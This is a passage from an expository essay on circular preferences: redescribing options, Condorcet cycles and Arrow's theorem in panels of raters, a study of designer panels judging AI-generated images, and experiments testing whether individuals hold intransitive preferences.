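A judge caught by the attraction effect could still try Broome's remedy. She could say that A+ in the company of its clumsy twin is a different option from A+ alone, and that she happens to prefer the ballad to one and not to the other. Filipović shows that this excuse always works. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C", and her preferences form a ranking:

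A beside B > B > C > A beside C

The recipe works whatever A, B and C are, so it can turn any cycle into a ranking. Amos Tversky complained in 1975 that, unless it is restricted, this kind of reinterpretation leaves the theory of rational choice empty. If every judge satisfies transitivity whatever she says, satisfying it is no evidence that her judgments are rational.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues give the general reason why choices cannot violate consistency conditions when the description of each option includes the whole menu it was offered on. Each option then appears on only one menu. The conditions compare choices from different menus that share options, and under this description no two menus share any.

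Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose a framework in which someone specifies, for each item, which menus make a relevant difference to choosing it. Under the rule of politeness, taking an apple from a tray of two is the same option as taking one from a tray of five, but taking the only apple is a different option. The ordinary consistency conditions apply in full if no menu makes a difference and exclude nothing if every menu does, and the framework allows for cases in between. Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that redescribing options in this way can make inconsistent choices consistent, but never the reverse. Each new distinction therefore makes the conditions easier to satisfy and needs to be justified.

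Baccelli and Mongin have a further objection that applies even to the polite guest. Once her options are described as "second-largest slice" and so on, contraction consistency no longer connects her two menus. Her choices therefore don't break the rule, but the rule doesn't explain them either. Baccelli and Mongin would prefer a restated rule under which her first choice implies her second.

Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura propose something close to this. They treat the options that a norm forbids as though they were not on the menu. The guest may not take the largest slice, so she takes the best of what is left. Baccelli and Mongin observe that the rule is still satisfied trivially for Sen's two plates, since y is permitted on one and forbidden on the other. But the proposal does constrain choices from other plates, because the guest must choose the same thing from any two menus that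 leave the same permitted options. If the largest of the three slices is replaced with an even larger one, x and y are still the permitted slices, so she cannot justify switching from y to x on grounds of politeness.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people do not always obey their norms. Someone who has not eaten a mango for five years may take the last mango from a tray, though he would never take the last pear. He is weighing politeness against appetite, and a method that deletes forbidden options cannot describe this trade-off.

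### Clear excuses and bad ones

Filipović tests the proposed limits on redescription by comparing Maurice with an investor called Herb. Herb wants only a good return, and he is choosing among shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. Asked why, he says that he hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, but likes it when the alternative is Renault. Maurice seems to have a good excuse for his cyclic preferences and Herb a bad one, so a satisfactory limit should allow Maurice's excuse and rule out Herb's.

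Under the most generous limit, an option's description includes everything that matters to the person choosing. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, had something like this in mind. This limit allows Maurice's distinction, but it also allows Herb's, since Herb cares which share is the alternative.

James Dreier proposed a stricter version. Outcomes count as different only if the person has a preference between them, and the redescribed preferences must be consistent even where no real choice could reveal them. Maurice ranks staying at home without cowardice above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, so he must also prefer staying at home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because refusing mountaineering makes him a coward, but he can imagine it. If he finds that he would still rather go mountaineering, his preferences are intransitive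 and cowardice does not explain them.

This is a useful question to ask Maurice, but it does not stop Herb. He can simply say that he prefers Fiat-beside-Renault to Volkswagen, which fits his other feelings. Filipović concludes that any limit based on the chooser's own concerns will be too permissive, because the chooser can use the same concerns that produced the cycle to draw the distinctions that remove it.

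Broome's limit separates Maurice from Herb, because cowardice is a reason to think worse of staying at home, while the name of the other company is no reason to think worse of a share in Fiat. Cases in between are harder. In one that Filipović imagines, Maurice instead explains that if he stays at home he will watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing that after refusing to climb one. It is hard to say whether feeling silly is a justifier. If it is, Broome has to explain why Herb's hatred is not, since both are unpleasant feelings that a particular alternative causes. He would need an account of which feelings are reasonable, and consistency alone cannot provide it.

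Dreier has a different objection to Broome's limit, which is that a good reason for a choice may exist without being the person's actual reason. If the guest took the smaller slice because she misjudged the sizes, she made a mistake, even though politeness would have been a good reason for the same choice. Baccelli and Mongin find this persuasive. They would rather rely on the person's actual preferences, and use Broome's method only when asking about them is impractical or unnecessary. For example, nobody needs to ask about the invitation to tea and cocaine, because the visitor's reason is obvious. Baccelli and Mongin add that asking also has limits, because people may not understand the distinctions a theorist draws on their behalf.

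Filipović would not redescribe the options. He counts staying at home as one option, whatever Maurice turned down, and holds that Maurice's preferences are both intransitive and rational. On his view, transitivity is a sound requirement in some settings but not in others, and a way of choosing should be judged by how well it performs. Maurice might accept the first offer that is good enough and so avoid cycling through the options.

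| Limit on redescription | Maurice | Herb | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever matters to the chooser | Excused | Excused | Excuses almost anyone |
| Actual preferences, including imagined choices (Dreier) | Excused if his other preferences fit | Excused if his other preferences fit | A determined eccentric can always pass |
| Differences that justify a preference (Broome) | Excused | Not excused | Needs an account of good reasons |
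| No finer description (Filipović) | Intransitive but rational | Intransitive | Needs another test to fault Herb |

Broome's limit is less troublesome for judges than for choosers. Filipović objects that it overrules what people care about, and that telling Herb which of his feelings count requires a whole theory of value. But a judge has agreed to answer someone else's question, which excludes most of her own concerns. If a client asks Herb which share will earn more, his dislike of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is also available is irrelevant, and his cycle is a plain error. If a magazine asks a reader which of two poems is better, she may mention anything that bears on their quality. She may say that reading C showed her that A was copied from it, but not that she dislikes choosing A when C is there. Some cases remain open, such as whether a poem is less original because two others on the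 shortlist use the same conceit, and the people who set the question have to decide what they meant.

A reason should also apply beyond the case it excuses. Maurice's explanation implies that staying at home will look worse to him whenever he turns down something out of fear, so he should react to an offer of skydiving much as he does to mountaineering. If he cheerfully stays at home instead of skydiving, and fear is his only reason, the explanation is in doubt. Herb's feelings, by contrast, imply nothing about a fourth company until he reports how he feels about it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues likewise assume that the relevant distinctions are fixed independently of the choices they are used to explain. Generality is not enough, though. A critic may always think less of a poem when the other poet is famous, but the other poet's fame is a bad reason for thinking that the poem is worse.

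## Cycles produced by combining many raters

A panel can give circular verdicts even when each of its members has a consistent ranking. The French mathematician Condorcet described the problem in the late eighteenth century. Suppose three raters rank three poems:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | C | A | B |

The panel decides each pair by majority vote. Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The panel's three verdicts, each decided by two votes to one, form a cycle. Muñoz's three philosophers formed a cycle in the same way, with criteria in place of raters.

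### How likely a cycle is

There are six ways to rank three poems, so three raters can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. The combinations that lead to the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A are easy to count:

1. Each of the three verdicts needs at least two votes, so the cycle needs at least six votes in all.
2. A rater with a consistent ranking can support at most two of the three verdicts. Three raters therefore supply at most six votes, and each of them must supply exactly two.
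3. Only the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB support two of the verdicts, and each opposes a different one.
4. With exactly six votes, each verdict must win by two to one. The raters must therefore hold all three rankings, one each, which can happen in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways.

The cycle in the other direction can also arise in six ways. If the three raters choose their rankings at random, the chance of a cycle is therefore 12/216 (5.6%). The chance rises to 5/72 (6.9%) for five raters and approaches 8.8% as the panel grows. Adding poems raises it further, because there are more groups of three that could form a cycle.

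Real voters do not choose at random, and large groups rarely produce cycles. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, found cycles in 17% of polls with at least ten votes but in only 2.1% of those with at least 100. Expert panels are usually smaller still, with fewer than ten members.

### Why the cycle accuses no rater

The panel's three verdicts are only counts of votes, so "most raters prefer A to B", "most raters prefer B to C" and "most raters prefer C to A" can all be true. If "better than" is transitive, a single reader who judged A better than B, B better than C and C better than A would be wrong about at least one pair. The panel's verdicts lead to the same contradiction only if someone treats each majority as establishing which poem is better.

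If the poems have a correct order, at least two of the three raters have it wrong, since all three rankings differ. The cycle is no further evidence against any of them.

A panel's majority verdicts can be free of cycles even when some of its members' verdicts are not. If two raters rank three poems A, B, C and a third gives circular verdicts, the majority still ranks them A, B, C. A cycle in the majority verdicts can also come from the members themselves, as it does when every rater holds the same circular preferences. Determining whether the raters are consistent therefore requires their individual verdicts.

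### What Arrow's theorem adds

*The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) explains that majority voting respects unanimity, compares two items without reference to others and lets no single rater decide everything, but does not always produce a ranking. Arrow's theorem, which generalises Condorcet's paradox, shows that every other rule that uses only rankings has some defect too. The theorem applies to raters just as it does to the criteria in AI benchmarks.

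One standard proof uses Condorcet's three rankings to show that a single rater must decide everything under any rule that always produces a ranking, respects unanimity, and compares two items without regard to the others. Majority voting meets the last two conditions but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking.

A group of raters is decisive if the panel always adopts any preference the whole group shares. Because the rule respects unanimity, the full panel is decisive. Any decisive group with at least two members can be split into two parts. Suppose the first part ranks the poems A, B, C; the second part ranks them B, C, A; and everyone outside the group ranks them C, A, B. Everyone in the decisive group prefers B to C, so the panel puts B above C.

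The panel must also rank A. If it ranks A level with B or higher, then A is above C, which only the first part wanted. If it ranks A below B, then only the second part gets the ranking it wanted for that pair. Either way, one part has prevailed alone on some pair. A further step, which relies on the panel's ranking of two items not depending on any others, shows that this part is decisive for every pair. Every decisive group of two or more therefore contains a smaller decisive group, and repeating the argument leads to a single rater whose preferences always prevail.

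An organiser who wants a ranking has to accept some drawback. If the raters' ranks are averaged, adding a new entry can reverse the order of two others, as happened with the AI benchmarks. The theorem does not apply if raters give scores instead of rankings, but adding up the scores assumes that one rater's seven out of ten means the same as another's.

The organiser can also do without a ranking. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the maximal lottery, which picks an item at random, with chances set so that no alternative would beat the lottery on average. If one item beats all the others, the lottery always picks it. Each of the three poems above has a one-in-three chance, reflecting the panel's lack of a decision.

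### Hume's joint verdict

In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), the philosopher David Hume proposed that the standard of beauty is the joint verdict of "true judges", critics who have good sense, delicate perception, practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice.

Philosophers disagree about whether such critics would agree. *Hume's Standard of Taste* (2016), a post on a blog about aesthetics, contrasts two answers. Malcolm Budd sees no reason to expect everyone who meets Hume's conditions to feel the same way about a work. James Shelley replies that true judges never disagree, a position the post mostly supports but calls "rather extreme". If Shelley is right, the joint verdict is the ranking that all the critics share, and it cannot form a cycle. If Budd is right, we need a rule for combining the critics' verdicts, and pairwise majority voting might not give a standard.

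Hume himself accepted some differences of taste as blameless. He remarked that a reader's favourite author might be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Imagine a panel of three critics of those ages, with these full rankings:

- **Aged twenty:** Ovid, Horace, Tacitus
- **Aged forty:** Horace, Tacitus, Ovid
- **Aged fifty:** Tacitus, Ovid, Horace

A majority of Hume's critics prefer Ovid to Horace, Horace to Tacitus, and Tacitus to Ovid. But Hume gives only each critic's favourite, and the cycle arises only if the fifty-year-old, the oldest, ranks Ovid second. If taste moves steadily from Ovid towards Tacitus with age, he should rank Horace second instead. The rankings are then single-peaked, and Horace beats both others by majority vote. Blameless disagreement therefore threatens Hume's standard only when it takes certain forms.

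### Two panels of designers

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) measured how often panels of experts produce cycles. They recruited ten professional graphic designers with four to ten years of experience and randomly divided them into two panels of five. For each prompt, such as a request for a poster or an advertisement, four AI image generators each produced one image. The designers compared the images in pairs, without knowing which generator had made them.

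The first panel judged overall preference and four aspects of style. The second judged overall preference and how accurately each image followed the prompt in three respects. Each of the nine criteria had its own 80 prompts, which makes 720 prompts and 3,600 individual rankings. Zhu and colleagues found no cycles in any designer's released judgments. The panels' majority verdicts were less orderly:

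| Panel and criterion | Prompts with a majority cycle (of 80) | Pairs on which two designers agreed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Style: overall preference | 12 | 58% |
| Style: mood and tone | 10 | 57% |
| Style: visual hierarchy | 7 | 56% |
| Style: colour harmony | 11 | 55% |
| Style: typography | 6 | 56% |
| Accuracy: overall preference | 12 | 58% |
| Accuracy: colour | 9 | 57% |
| Accuracy: layout | 12 | 59% |
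| Accuracy: text | 5 | 61% |

The cycle rates range from 6% to 15%, with cycles on 84 of the 720 prompts (12%) overall. Five raters with random rankings would produce a cycle on 21% of prompts, much higher than the 6.9% for three images, because four images contain four groups of three. The rates for visual hierarchy, both kinds of typography, and colour accuracy were low enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

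For comparison, Zhu and colleagues drew small panels of the same size from older collections of preferences. They found cycles in 11% of cases for sushi, 15% for films and 6% for AI-generated images in a photographic style.

Zhu and colleagues computed the majorities from the designers' individual rankings of the four images. A single ranking cannot contain a cycle, so all 84 cycles came from combining the rankings.

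### Were the designers really so consistent?

The absence of individual cycles is surprising. Suppose each designer has a firm ranking of the four images but picks the lower-ranked image in 1% of comparisons. A single mistake between neighbours in the ranking produces a different ranking, but a mistake on any of the other three pairs creates a cycle. About 3% of the 3,600 sets of choices, or just over a hundred, should then contain a cycle. Even with one mistake in a thousand comparisons, about eleven sets should contain one.

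Zhu and colleagues say that every designer compared all six pairs, but they also write that designers went on choosing "until their ranking was settled". If the software stopped once the earlier choices implied a ranking, it could have prevented cycles, because a designer who had picked A over B and B over C would never have had to compare A with C. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) describes a related study on the same platform, in which the interface showed every pair and then displayed the resulting ranking. Seeing that ranking might have encouraged people to be consistent in later tasks, but it could have removed a cycle only if they could go back and change their answers, which neither paper mentions.

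Data processing could also have removed any cycles. Zhu and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each designer's six choices and ranked the images by their estimated scores. Rebuilding the six choices from that ranking would have eliminated every cycle, but they say they released the original choices as well as the rankings. Any cycle among four images also leaves at least two of them with the same number of wins, and the model gives those images equal scores. A strict ranking would then have needed a tie-breaking rule, and Zhu and colleagues do not mention one. This suggests no cycles reached this step, but it does not show whether the designers never produced any or the software had already prevented them.

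The designers may also have formed a ranking after the first few comparisons and answered the rest from memory. That would explain why they were so consistent about close decisions, but hardly why they never pressed the wrong button on pairs further apart in their ranking. Some step that enforced consistency seems more likely than 3,600 flawless sets of choices. A record of every click, in order, would show which explanation is right. Without one, finding zero cycles is weak evidence that professional designers have transitive tastes.

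### Two camps never produce a cycle

Zhu and colleagues argue that panel cycles should be rarer than among random raters if the designers share a weak common ranking, with individual variation around it, and more common if they belong to factions with incompatible tastes. All nine cycle rates were below 21%, so Zhu and colleagues rule out factions and recommend training one model of the designers' shared taste rather than several models for different tastes.

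The argument fails if there are two factions. Suppose three designers rank the images A, B, C, D and the other two rank them D, C, B, A. The larger faction wins every pairwise vote by three to two, so the majority ranking is A, B, C, D and there is no cycle. With any two rankings and any odd number of raters, the vote is unanimous where the factions agree, and the larger faction wins where they disagree. The majority verdicts therefore always match the larger faction's ranking, and even a panel that is as divided as possible can have a cycle rate of zero. Factions of equal size tie where they disagree, which also produces no cycle of majorities.

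Zhu and colleagues also measured agreement, which would reveal camps with exactly opposite rankings. Two designers on such a panel would agree on only 40% of pairs on average, well below the observed 55% to 61%. But agreement rates would not reveal a milder division. Suppose that A and B are photographs and C and D are drawings. Three designers prefer photographs and rank the images A, B, C, D, while two prefer drawings and rank them C, D, A, B. The camps agree that A is the better photograph and C the better drawing, but disagree on the other four pairs. Two designers then agree on 60% of pairs on average, which is within the observed range, and the panel never produces a cycle.

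In the real votes, the designers were unanimous on 17% of pairs, split four to one on 36%, and split three to two on 47%. The two camps would never split four to one if every member followed their camp's ranking, but if members sometimes departed from it, both four-to-one votes and occasional cycles would appear. The low cycle rates could come from either that kind of panel or one with a weak shared taste.

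Cycles become common only with particular kinds of division. If a panel consists of three equal camps, each with a different ranking of three works, only two of the twenty possible sets of rankings produce a cycle. Camps of unequal size can also produce one. If two raters rank the works A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B, the majority preferences form a cycle. The low rates of cycles in the TASTE study are good evidence against a persistent split of that kind.

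Theoretical work on voting also gives reason to doubt that factions generally raise the cycle rate. List and Goodin (2001), in *An Implication of the k-option Condorcet jury mechanism*, studied rankings of three options that depart slightly but systematically from randomness. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a cycle usually falls to zero. In the less common cases where the rankings in the whole population already favour a cycle, the chance rises to one, because a large enough sample will reproduce that cycle. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, likewise treat random rankings as the case most likely to produce cycles, although List and Goodin's result shows exceptions. Most kinds of structured disagreement, including many with factions, would therefore produce a lower cycle rate than random rankings.

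### What the pooled verdict hides

The direct way to look for factions is to check whether the same designers side with each other from one prompt to the next. Zhu and colleagues could do part of this because each panel kept the same five members. On the style panel, one designer was in the pair that disagreed most for each of the five criteria. On the accuracy panel, one designer was in that pair for three of the four criteria.

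Zhu and colleagues treat these designers as sources of general disagreement rather than members of a faction, and suggest giving their verdicts less weight or asking for a second round of ratings. Giving a designer less weight improves the data if she disagrees with the panel because she is careless, but it removes a taste from the data if she has a settled taste that nobody else shares. A designer who chose at random would agree with each colleague on about half of all pairs, while one whose taste was opposed to theirs would agree on reliably fewer than half. Repeating some of the comparisons would also help distinguish carelessness from settled taste, since a person with a settled taste should mostly give the same answers again.

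Individual votes also show how decisive each majority was. Nearly half of the pairs in the TASTE study split three to two, so the result would have reversed if one designer in the majority had changed her mind. On average, a designer sided with her panel's majority on 74% of pairs. That figure overstates the agreement, because her own vote helps to form the majority. Five people voting at random would average 69% agreement. (Zhu and colleagues give 62.5% as the chance figure, but the probabilities they list for each split imply 68.75%.) An AI model trained only on the winners would treat a three-to-two vote and a unanimous one as equally clear.

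Raters' comments can show why they disagree. In Hopkins and colleagues' study, one professional compared an AI-generated advertisement to luxury fashion photography, while another thought it looked cheap. Averaging their scores would make the image look mediocre, which neither of them thought. Hopkins and colleagues also measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 as designs moved from early ideas to final edits. Agreement on advertisements rose from 0.35 to 0.55 as raters turned to things people can check, such as typography and contrast. Agreement on web pages fell from 0.48 to 0.33 because all the pages were acceptable by the last stage and raters increasingly chose by personal taste. These figures are rough because each type of design had only about five raters, but they suggest that disagreement can increase as obvious faults disappear.

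When each rater compares only one pair, some information is permanently lost. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of methods for training AI models on people's preferences, cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise verdicts alone cannot reveal what types of rater a group contains, and that rankings of at least three items are necessary. If half of a large group ranks three poems A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if every rater tossed a coin.

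The same loss makes it impossible to tell a divided group from a group of people with circular tastes. Suppose two-thirds of verdicts favour A over B, two-thirds B over C, and two-thirds C over A. The group may be split into three equal camps with Condorcet's rankings, in which case no member has a circular preference. Or every member may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but give the opposite answer a third of the time. Having each person judge all three pairs would help distinguish these cases, because nobody's verdicts form a cycle in the divided group, while about a third of people's do in the other. The same ambiguity can arise with a single AI model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes some of a model's cycles to several competing rankings within it.

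## Whether human judges really hold circular preferences

If a person answers the same questions many times and usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, her preferences may be circular, or her ranking of the three may vary from day to day, as rankings vary between members of a divided group. Psychologists have argued for decades about how to tell which is true, mostly over an experiment with five gambles.

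### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles on purpose. He asked students to choose between pairs of these gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some students to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. But the difference in chance between a and e is easy to see, so they would prefer e to a. This rule, which psychologists call a lexicographic semiorder, has the same structure as Handfield's "ertnog".

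Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took part in a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight whose choices already tended this way. These eight came back once a week for five weeks and chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times in all, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. For six of the eight, the majority choices contained at least one cycle, always in the predicted direction. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80%, d over e 85%, and e over a 85%.

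Tversky's other experiment came closer to testing value judgments. Students chose which of two college applicants to admit, based on how each ranked in intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. The instructions said that intellectual ability mattered most, but the brighter applicants were always less stable and less sociable. Tversky again screened the students, keeping 15 of 36, and tailored a set of five applicants to each student's earlier choices. Majority choices formed a cycle in 31% of the groups of three applicants, compared with the 20% he would expect from students with transitive but wavering preferences.

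None of these students had noticed the cycles, and a few denied that they could have produced any. After seeing his record, one said he must have made a mistake. But when Tversky explained the rule that would lead to such choices, the student called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

### Why a majority cycle is not enough

Tversky tested a condition called weak stochastic transitivity. It requires that if a person chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they also choose A over C at least half the time. A clear violation rules out the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item one fixed score.

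It does not rule out a judge whose ranking changes. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a professor who meets a student three times a week and always chooses whichever of two places is nearer to where she has been teaching:

| Day | Nearest | Next | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
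| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

She chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle even though she has an ordinary ranking on any given day. This is Condorcet's paradox with days in place of voters. A reader's choices among three poems could also form a cycle if she cared most about imagery on one day, rhythm on another and feeling on a third.

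### Testing for a mixture of rankings

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a different test. They suppose that a person draws each answer from one of several rankings, all of them transitive, and they work out which choice percentages such a mixture could produce. With three items there are only six rankings to check:

| Ranking | A over B | B over C | C over A | Number true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
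| A, B, C | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| B, C, A | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| C, A, B | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| A, C, B | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| B, A, C | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| C, B, A | No | No | Yes | 1 |

Every ranking makes either one or two of the three statements true. However often the person uses each ranking, the average number of true statements must lie between one and two. That average is the sum of the three probabilities, so

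1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

Suppose all three probabilities are 0.6. The majority choices form a cycle, but the sum is 1.8, which a mixture can produce. For example, the person could use the first three rankings in equal shares 80% of the time and the last three in equal shares the other 20%. If all three probabilities are above two-thirds, the sum is more than 2 and no mixture of rankings can produce it.

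A person can also fail this test without a majority cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a second professor who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. His majority choices give the ranking A, B, C, but his probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, which add up to 2.1, above the limit of 2. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (2026), which applies the mixture model to AI, points out that passing either test does not guarantee passing the other.

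With four or five items, the probabilities fit a mixture if every group of three meets the condition. With six or more, they must meet further conditions.

Long cycles are harder to detect than short ones. A ranking can agree with four of the five steps in a cycle of five gambles, so a mixture of rankings can produce a cycle in which the person makes each choice 80% of the time. Tversky's first participant, whose choices look plainly circular, followed the cycle an average of 82% of the time across the five steps, barely above that limit.

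### The same data and a new experiment

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied their test to Tversky's eight participants, six had percentages outside the limits for a mixture. For five of the six, the excess was small enough to be due to chance, which left one person whose choices a mixture could not explain. Tversky had picked these eight from a group of 18 because they seemed likely to produce cycles.

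The researchers then ran their own experiment with 18 unscreened students at the University of Illinois. The students chose among Tversky's gambles with the prizes raised for inflation, a second set of cash gambles with equal average winnings, and a third set with prizes such as sandwiches, film rentals and paperbacks. They compared each pair 20 times. One student failed the test on both sets of cash gambles, and no one else failed on any set. Two failures in 54 tests is no more than would be expected by chance at the usual 5% level, although both would be unlikely to come from the same student by chance.

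The results also show that we can learn little from counting circular triads. On Tversky's gambles, the student who failed produced 29 circular triads over the 20 rounds. Another student produced 42, yet that student's percentages fitted a mixture of rankings perfectly.

### Birnbaum's objection

Michael Birnbaum agreed that the evidence for circular preferences was weak, but he did not accept that passing the mixture test is evidence of transitive preferences. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011), he gives the example of someone who makes all three comparisons in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the other 34 all three preferences are reversed. The three probabilities are each 0.66 and add up to 1.98, so she passes, although her answers are circular in every round. Someone who tosses a coin for every answer also passes,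 with a sum of 1.5.

A person with a single ranking can also fail the test. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) gives the example of someone who always ranks the items A, B, C but accidentally gives the wrong answer 10% of the time for A and B, 10% for B and C, and 30% for A and C. This person's percentages are the same as the second professor's. This pattern of errors may be rare, because people usually make the fewest mistakes about the items furthest apart in their ranking.

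Birnbaum's remedy is to look at which answers occur together, and to measure error by asking each question twice in a short session. He assumes that the person's real preferences stay the same during the session, so that any change of answer is a slip. If the chance of a slip is e, the two answers will differ with probability

2e(1 − e)

A person who changes 18% of her answers therefore has an error rate of 10%.

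Suppose a judge ranks three poems A, B, C, in that order, and has a 10% chance of answering each pairwise question wrongly. She will appear to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%, of her passes through the questions. But she will show that cycle on both of two passes in the same session less than 1% of the time. A judge who really has the circular preference, with the same error rate, will show it on both passes 53% of the time. A cycle that recurs within a session is therefore much stronger evidence of a circular preference than a cycle that appears once.

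The two methods make different assumptions about how people's answers vary. The statistical test that Regenwetter and colleagues used assumes that each answer is independent of earlier ones. Birnbaum found that 15 of the 18 students in their study answered more similarly in rounds close together than in rounds far apart. We would expect this if people's preferences drift during an experiment, but it is unlikely if they draw a new ranking for every question.

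Birnbaum also picked out a student who had passed the mixture test on Tversky's gambles. Among four of the gambles, this student usually took the larger prize when choosing between neighbours (80%, 85% and 90% of the time), but only 20% of the time when choosing between the two furthest apart. The complete cycle appeared in 12 of the 20 rounds. If the student had drawn each answer separately from a mixture of rankings, the chance of that cycle would be at most 32% per round. He cautions that there were five ways to choose four gambles from the set, which made it more likely that a striking pattern would appear by chance.

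### How many people are circular on Birnbaum's method

Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, had already tried the method on gambles like Tversky's. In one condition with 327 participants, they estimated that only 1% truly had circular preferences among the three gambles they examined.

Other gambles produce more cycles. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed groups of three in which each gamble will probably pay more than the next. In this example, each gamble has three equally likely prizes:

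| Gamble | Prizes |
|---|---|
| X | 15, 15, 3 |
| Y | 10, 10, 10 |
| Z | 27, 5, 5 |

Suppose gamble X pays more than gamble Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than gamble Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Anyone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Butler and Pogrebna found that a cycle could be the most common pattern when people chose between gambles like these.

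In his 2021 study, Birnbaum gave four of these groups to students in 30 sessions, asking each question twice per session. He left out two students who seemed to answer at random. Of the remaining 22, 20 had a proper ranking as their most common pattern, but seven had significant circular preferences at least some of the time. One of them showed the cycle just described about 95% of the time. Another began with mostly transitive answers, then gave the same circular answers to all four groups every time in the last eight sessions.

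That student would have passed the mixture test on all four groups, because the earlier answers kept the overall percentages within the limits. Two more of the seven would have passed. Birnbaum's method has its own difficulties, since its assumptions about error did not fit the answers of three of the 22, including the student who settled into a cycle. But that student's cycles are obvious from the list of answers.

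### Comparing one feature at a time

Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, proposed a simple account of how the cycles in Tversky's experiment arise. People compare the two prizes, then the two chances of winning, and weigh one difference against the other. If the difference in chance grows in importance faster than the difference in prize as the gambles get further apart, people will choose the larger prize when two gambles are close together and the better chance when they are far apart. Unlike Tversky's rule, this account doesn't require people to ignore any differences.

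In their model, the probability of choosing the larger prize depends only on how many steps apart the gambles are, a number written d:

P(larger prize) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₀ + a₁d))

Here e is the mathematical constant, and a₀ and a₁ are fitted to each person. For Tversky's first participant they are 2.52 and −0.98. The table compares the model with this person's choices and with a mixture of five rankings, each used equally often: abcde, bcdea, cdeab, deabc and eabcd.

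| Steps apart | Actual choices of the larger prize | Ranyard and colleagues' model | Mixture of five rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 82% | 80% |
| 2 | 65% | 64% | 60% |
| 3 | 43% | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% | 20% |

The circular and transitive accounts make almost the same predictions, so 20 answers per pair are too few to distinguish them. But the transitive account, which relies on a mixture of rankings, is much less believable. Under the ranking cdeab, the participant likes the middle gamble, c, best, yet prefers a, the longest shot, to b, which lies between a and c. If people differed from day to day only in how much risk they liked, their rankings would be single-peaked, and a mixture of single-peaked rankings cannot produce a majority cycle. It is also hard to think of a reason for this participant's rankings to change, whereas the professor's had an obvious cause in where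 she taught.

### How the count depends on the test

Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, brought together several ways of counting. For Tversky's eight participants, the number who break each condition is as follows:

| Condition and test | Participants who break it (of 8) |
|---|---|
| No majority cycle: Tversky's test | 5 |
| No majority cycle: correction by Iverson and Falmagne in 1985 | 1 |
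| No majority cycle: newer significance test | 3 |
| No majority cycle: Bayesian test | 6 |
| Mixture of rankings: Regenwetter and colleagues | 1 |
| Mixture of rankings: Ranyard and colleagues' count | 2 |
| Mixture of rankings: Bayesian test | 3 |

Tversky used a standard statistical formula that does not work when the best transitive fit lies on the edge of what transitivity allows. Correcting this cut his five significant cases to one, and a more accurate method later raised the number to three. The two counts for the mixture test differ because one participant falls right at the 5% threshold. The Bayesian tests compare how well each condition predicts the data with how well a model that allows any percentages does, and they find more violations than the significance tests. The table omits Birnbaum's method because it requires knowing which answers occurred together, and the surviving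 records give only the percentages.

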